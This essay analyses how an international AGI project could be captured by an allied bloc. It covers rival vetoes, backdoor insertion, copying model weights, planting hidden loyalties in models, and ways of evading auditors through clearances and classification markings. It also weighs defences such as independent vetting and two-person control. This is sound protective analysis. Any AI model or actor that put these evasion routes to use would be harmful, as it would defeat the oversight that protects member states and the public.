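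Osmar can also delay its consent to get something in return. Suppose a month's delay harms the other members 20 times as much as it harms Osmar. The others would accept any demand that harms them less than the delay would, and Osmar can hold out for a lot because it loses much less by waiting. It might ask for computing power, a copy of the weights or concessions in a border dispute. The project can limit this problem by giving Osmar a veto over only a few decisions that routine work doesn't depend on.

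Rivals may also spy on the project or damage it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a rival could use shared work to improve its own AI or insert a backdoor. An inspector might also learn about a data centre's hardware and its weaknesses. If the rival helps design the inspection technology, it could build in a way to fake its compliance.

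Inspection rules can limit what inspectors learn. The Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. MIRI's draft treaty lets inspectors examine training code but forbids them to take data or storage devices out of the building. These limits also make inspectors easier to deceive, so an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would probably need more access than an Open Skies crew gets.

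Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared safety procedures than on infrastructure or on testing models for dangerous abilities. That judgment supports giving a rival an auditing role but not a role in building the AI.

Rivals have managed much closer cooperation elsewhere. The United States and Russia share the International Space Station, and several rival powers are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. ITER is nine years behind schedule, a delay that a company or country racing to build AGI would find intolerable. Neither project gives its members a chance to take over the world, so they are weak evidence that rivals would respect each other's vetoes over AGI.

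### Would the United States join?

A rival's veto protects nobody if the leading country stays out because of it. MacAskill's plan for Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States wouldn't accept its inclusion.

MacAskill also compares his plan with a UN-led project. A UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. But he thinks it would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian countries, and could stall in the Security Council. He prefers democracies in charge because he expects them to be more open to moral reflection, compromise and trade.

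He acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict, and therefore wants to encourage China to join later. He also wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal the weights or threaten the members.

If China bought more than 1% of the project, it would get a seat on the board as an observer with some votes, but without a veto or a key. It is unclear how hard China would be to expel, because MacAskill's list of major decisions includes turning away an applicant but not expelling an existing member. If expulsion is an ordinary decision, the United States could expel China alone.

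Some invented numbers illustrate how much American reluctance matters. In the earlier probability model, adding an independent rival whose consent was necessary cut the chance of a seizure from 3% to 0.3%. Suppose Verran might respond to a demand for this veto by leaving and building AGI alone, and that if it did, there would be a 10% chance of its leaders using the AGI to take power. Insisting on the veto then reduces the overall risk only if the chance that Verran leaves is below about 28%. If the chance is higher, an observer from Osmar may be the best the other members can get.

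### A deal between the rivals

Rivals sometimes cooperate against other states. In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which had denounced each other for years, signed a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them, and both invaded Poland the following month. Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later, but by then the two had already partitioned Poland.

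An allied bloc and its rival count as two independent parties, so if no other country has a veto, any decision needs the consent of at most two. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China could loosen the restrictions for themselves, and no other government could vote against it. Scher and colleagues keep the number of governments that must approve changes small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

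Rivals could find it easier than allies to divide the gains from a seizure. When Verran promised Marsk a share, Marsk could not enforce the promise because it had no comparable AI. If Verran and Osmar each have a full copy of the weights and enough computers to run it, each can enforce a deal by threatening to retaliate. It is therefore dangerous to offer a rival a copy of the weights in exchange for joining.

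Adding a neutral state can help if its consent is required. If a seizure needs Verran's bloc, Osmar and Ister, and Ister belongs to neither side, three independent parties must agree to it. However, this also gives another government the power to delay the project or demand concessions.

### Deterrence from outside

A rival may be able to restrain the project without joining it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

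*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the argument for MAIM in three steps. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China therefore acts to prevent this. Third, the United States backs down because it doesn't want to risk a world war.

Applied to a joint project, this gives China some influence over a capture by a bloc, even if China has no seat in the project. But an outsider can't easily tell an honest project from a captured one. China may act too early and wreck a project that was harming nobody, or wait for proof and find that the bloc has already copied the weights.

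A rival state's observer inside the project would know more than outsiders, and her government could respond from outside. The bloc would also have less reason to expel her, because sending her home would warn the state most willing to retaliate. But if the project expelled her for ordinary spying, her government could mistake the expulsion for a sign of capture and retaliate.

Aarne and Petrie have a simple model that shows when the threat of a race is enough to keep two rival blocs in an agreement. A bloc gains nothing by breaking the agreement if

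*W* × (1 − *D*) × *p* < 1.

*W* is the value of winning a race for AI dominance, compared with 1 for continued cooperation. *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the bloc wins if it breaks the agreement first. If *W* is 1.5 and *D* is 10%, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 74%.

A rival's observer or operator reduces *p* by giving the bloc less of a head start. But whether the bloc still gains by breaking the agreement depends heavily on how much it wants to win. If *W* is 3, it gains whenever *p* is above 37%, so an evenly matched race would still look attractive.

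Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 extension of MAIM, combines these threats with an international institution that would concentrate most advanced computing power in a few places and supervise AI development there. A minority of its member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computers remotely. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could attack the data centres, which would be built far from cities to limit casualties.

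In a project with seven members, 30% rounds up to three, so Ister, Quill and Osmar could shut down the computers if they all agreed. Verran's bloc would need only one of them to hold back, so the seizure would still take two parties, the same number as for the keys. If any two members could shut down the computers, the seizure would take three parties, but Osmar would then need only one partner to halt the project for its own purposes.

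The bloc can't remove the threat of a missile attack by outvoting or expelling the state that makes it. But few states could carry out such an attack on American soil, and doing so might start a nuclear war. The attack would also achieve much less once the bloc had moved a copy of the weights to a secret site.

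## How do intelligence ties and security clearances change the count?

A project can admit a rival, or a dozen neutral states, and still end up with an allied bloc in all its critical roles. Secrecy rules can cause this even if the treaty never mentions the nationality of staff:

1. The project classifies its most important work, so staff need a security clearance (official permission to see secrets) to do it.
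2. Governments vet their own nationals, since they hold the police and intelligence records.
3. Allies accept each other's clearances, while people from other countries wait for special permission or never get it.
4. Managers give the most sensitive posts to people who can see everything the job requires.

Each step is a sensible precaution against spies, so the filter can appear without anybody planning it.

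### What a clearance checks

The US rules for defence contractors, published in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require firms to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may involve classified information. A firm can make an exception for a foreigner with rare skills that a contract urgently needs, if no suitable American is readily available. Her access can't go above the "secret" level or include intelligence or anything that US officials haven't approved for release to her country. It also ends with the particular programme, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the agency that handles these cases.

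Under rules like these, a talented German engineer might be able to help train the AI, but she could hardly run the project's security, because that job depends on intelligence about who is trying to break in.

National vetting also tests loyalty to a country rather than to the project. Tully Legal's *Security Clearance Issues for Dual Citizens* explains that US investigators look for foreign influence and for a preference for another country. Someone who passes is unlikely to betray the United States, but she might still betray the project if the United States asked her to.

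In the invented project, the chance that a Marsk official helps Verran was 47.5% if Marsk's government picked her and 7.5% if the project picked her for her independence. With national clearances, the chance is probably between the two, because Marsk can refuse to clear candidates it finds too independent, even though it doesn't choose the official.

A government can also withdraw a clearance. When the US government suspends a contractor employee's clearance, the contractor must cut off her access immediately, wherever she is working. If a joint project followed the same rule, a government planning a seizure could lawfully remove an uncooperative auditor of its own nationality the week before.

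### Clearances that allies share

A citizen of a NATO country who works for an American contractor can see NATO secrets if her own government certifies her clearance and the two governments confirm it directly. DCSA limits this access to one NATO contract.

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, goes much further. Under *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* (eCFR), approved organisations in the three countries can exchange most American defence technology without a licence, subject to value limits and a list of excluded technologies. The final rule (Federal Register, 2025) confirms that classified items can qualify. By then, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined the approved list.

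eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* also lets staff at these organisations who are British or Australian citizens and hold another nationality receive classified defence items, if any of the three governments has cleared them to the equivalent of "secret". If Verran, Tole and Marsk had such an arrangement, Verran's vetting office could approve people for sensitive posts in all three countries. Deciding who gets a clearance would then be a critical role in its own right, and one government could perform it for the whole bloc.

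The boundaries of these arrangements don't always reflect who trusts whom. Some commenters wanted the AUKUS exemption to include Canada, and another suggested a general licence for allies such as NATO and Five Eyes partners. The State Department declined, mostly because Congress wrote the law for trade between the three AUKUS countries. Canada has its own older exemptions. A project that borrowed the AUKUS list would exclude Canadians because of how an American law was drafted, even though Canada belongs to NATO and the Five Eyes.

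### Who can read the documents

A releasability marking on a classified document shows which countries' officials may read it. In the United States, NOFORN means that no foreigner may read the document, while "REL TO USA, FVEY" means that the Five Eyes countries may. DSCU (2024), a US defence university, teaches that foreigners can potentially get access if sharing the information is in the best interest of the United States and they can protect it adequately.

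Classification markings can make an official much less useful as a check. Suppose the head of audit is German, and the security office records that somebody copied the model weights overnight. If the record is marked for the Five Eyes only, she may approve that month's audit without knowing about the copy. The bloc and the auditor have then both acted, but only the bloc knows that a seizure is under way. The plotters don't have to dismiss her or change the project's rules, because the office that writes a document normally chooses its marking.

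NATO has a partial solution. DCSA's guidance treats Americans who work directly for NATO as representing NATO's interests, and it lets them see only the American secrets that the United States has released to NATO. A joint project could have a single marking, "releasable to the project", and forbid narrower ones on its own records. An American and a German in the same post would then see the same files. The rule wouldn't cover secrets that the United States never gave the project, but it would cover the access logs and training code, which would belong to the project from the start.

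### From twelve nations to three

Suppose a US-based project has no nationality quotas, bases its secrecy rules on existing American ones, and is open to twelve nations: the nine founders in Forethought's plan, plus France, India and Brazil.

| Kind of work | Existing arrangement | Nations whose people qualify without special approval |
|---|---|---|
| Public research | None | All 12 |
| Unclassified defence technology | US exemption for staff who are nationals only of NATO or EU states, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland | 9 (South Korea, India and Brazil drop out) |
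| Intelligence about attempted break-ins | Five Eyes sharing | 5 (France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands drop out) |
| Classified defence technology without a licence | AUKUS exemption | 3 (Canada and New Zealand drop out) |

Managers who need a head of security next month will look first at Americans, Britons and Australians. If five critical roles were each equally likely to go to any of the twelve nationalities, those three would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling all five. If each role has a 90% chance of going to one of the three, that chance rises to 59%.

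If the three governments act together, they count as one independent party, and their staff could plant a hidden loyalty or copy the weights from a running machine without any other party's help. The other nine nations may still have votes and parts of the decryption key, but neither method requires them. If Australia would refuse to take part and its official's help is essential, the count is two.

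The example deliberately combines rules that governments wrote for weapons and intelligence, but a real project would probably write its own. People from the other nine nations could also apply for permission. Each application takes time, though, so a manager with two equally good candidates has a reason to choose the one who can start sooner.

### Current ties and the June 2026 order

Some of the ties that could produce this filter already extend to AI. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to improve how they share information on AI security, including through Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated AI evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In June the Five Eyes had jointly warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, according to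 Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

If a joint project needed auditors, people who had worked in both the British and Canadian AI institutes would be obvious candidates. A British head of audit and a Canadian deputy could then discuss a problem through a channel that their German and Japanese colleagues can't read. But the two governments have only agreed to explore exchanges. Two institutes that check each other's results might also be better at finding a hidden loyalty.

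The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was stricter because it gave allies no preference. The letter required a licence to give the models to any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It also covered "deemed exports", a legal term for giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States. US export rules don't normally treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order may have affected fewer of Anthropic's foreign employees than its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) suggests.

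On 26 June the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

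A similar order against a joint project would leave only Americans in any role that requires access to the AI. The count of independent parties in those roles would fall to one while the order lasted. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, which would be plenty of time to copy the weights.

It isn't clear that such an order would survive a legal challenge. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, says a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person is unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A joint project shouldn't rely on a lawsuit, though, because a court might take months to rule.

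### The case for intelligence ties

Clearances and shared intelligence protect the weights from theft. MacAskill's plan for Forethought requires security that can withstand cyberattacks by states, and he warns that including more countries could make this harder. A project that hired without serious vetting might avoid capture by a bloc, but a hostile state could then steal the AI and run it without restraints.

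The ties also save time. Over three months, about 18% of American licence requests for Australia and Britain involved technologies excluded from the AUKUS exemption. The State Department took an average of 16.6 days to process these requests, even though it was treating them as urgent. Delays like that for every new engineer or shared file could badly slow a project racing a competitor.

Intelligence partners may also notice misconduct that outsiders, such as India or Brazil, would miss. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, could leak the American request to spy on UN delegations only because GCHQ and the NSA worked so closely that the email reached her.

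Secrecy laws might stop a British officer who notices an American plot from warning Germany. The founding treaty could create an exception that lets staff report a suspected seizure to every member state, but they would still risk prison unless British and American law recognised the exception.

The risk of theft is a good reason to vet staff carefully, but a weaker reason to have allied governments do the vetting if someone else can do it well.

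### A vetting body of its own

The project could have its own vetting body, with investigators from inside and outside the bloc, and treat a national clearance as neither necessary nor sufficient. In the invented project, an Osmar official could then run the audit after Verran had refused to clear her, which would raise the count for planting a hidden loyalty from one to two.

The American export rules are a partial precedent. They let an international organisation screen its employees before giving them unclassified defence technology. The organisation has to look for close contacts with restricted countries, such as regular travel there or a salary from there, and keep its records for five years in case US officials ask for them. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone. But the screening covers only ties to countries that the United States restricts, so it would not flag an employee's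 twenty years in British intelligence. This kind of screening is untested for a joint project's secret work and for ties to allies.

The project's board could enforce the body's decisions by refusing to confirm anyone the body had rejected. A bloc could still influence those decisions by sending the investigators damaging files about outsiders and clean ones about its own people. The host government could also deny visas or export licences to staff it disliked. To prevent that, the treaty would have to require the host to admit everyone the body approved.

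### Rules about past and present intelligence work

A ban on secondment from intelligence services would stop governments from openly lending their officers to the project. UNMOVIC tried a broader version when it put its inspectors on UN contracts, but no joint technology project is known to have tried one aimed at intelligence services. The ban would make an official less likely to obey her government, and so make it more reasonable to count her separately, but it wouldn't add a party by itself.

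The personnel office could enforce the ban against officers openly on loan from an intelligence service. But a service could evade it by having an officer resign on Friday and join the project on Monday, with a secret promise that she could have her old job back. The ban would also exclude some of the people who know most about defending computers against state hackers. The project could compromise by letting them advise it but keeping them out of critical roles.

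The project could instead make candidates disclose their past intelligence work. Governments already ask similar questions when they vet people for clearances. Disclosure would make the count of parties needed for a seizure more accurate, though it wouldn't change the actual number. If the heads of security and audit both spent ten years in the same agency, an analyst might count them as one party despite their different passports.

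The vetting body could check candidates' answers and dismiss anyone who lied. Secrecy laws may forbid honest candidates from answering, so member states would have to waive those laws for their nationals. A government that had planted an officer would give her a false history, so disclosure is better at revealing old loyalties than at catching infiltrators.

A waiting period would let former intelligence officers take critical roles only after, say, five years in other work. American law similarly bars recently retired military officers from becoming secretary of defence. Congress has waived that rule three times, for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. A joint project could make waivers harder by requiring the consent of every member outside the bloc. How a waiting period would affect a seizure is a guess, but like the ban on secondment, it would probably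 weaken loyalties without adding a party to the count.

A patient government could evade the rule by moving its people out of intelligence early, or by recruiting civilians who had never worked in it. Five years may also be longer than the project takes to build AGI, which would effectively make the rule a permanent ban.

### Splitting up allies

Some tasks require two people so that neither can act alone. Around 1960, American Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain needed a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys. This protected each country from a launch by the other, but it would not have prevented a launch that both governments wanted. A joint project that paired a Verran official with one from Marsk would have the same weakness.

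The project could therefore forbid officials whose countries share clearances from holding both halves of a pair. Verran could run training if Ister, Quill or Osmar ran the audit, and Marsk could hold one administrator's password if an outsider held the other. Of these staffing rules, only this one directly requires an outsider. It raises the count from one to two on every route that needs both halves of a pair. The rule extends ordinary two-person control, and nobody is known to have used it against an allied bloc.

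The outside members could enforce the two-signature rule by approving a public list of paired signatories and refusing to recognise any decision that lacked the second signature. The computers should also require both signatories' passwords, because a bloc that controls the building can ignore a refusal on paper. The bloc might still evade the rule by leaving an outsider's post empty or restricting what the outsider can read, and it could evade a quota in the same way.

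### Intelligence that only flows inward

Governments could send the project warnings about hackers and spies but receive nothing secret in return. UNMOVIC tried this with the tips it received about Iraqi weapons. In an AI project, this rule would stop the bloc from learning more than the other members about the weights, the security system and the staff. That would make it harder for the bloc to prepare in secret, but it wouldn't change the number of keys and signatures.

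A small intake office, ideally headed by someone from outside the bloc, could enforce the rule by receiving every report and logging every reply, but it can't stop an engineer from talking informally to her former colleagues.

Inward-only intelligence also doesn't stop Verran from inventing an emergency, such as an imminent theft of the weights, to get Ister's key. The project could require every keyholder to see the evidence, and a source outside the bloc to confirm it, before anyone releases the weights. Verran would then have to fool the outside source too, or tell Ister the truth and persuade it to join the capture. But a real warning might come from an agent whose identity Verran can't reveal, and the project would then have to leave the weights where they were while the hackers got closer.
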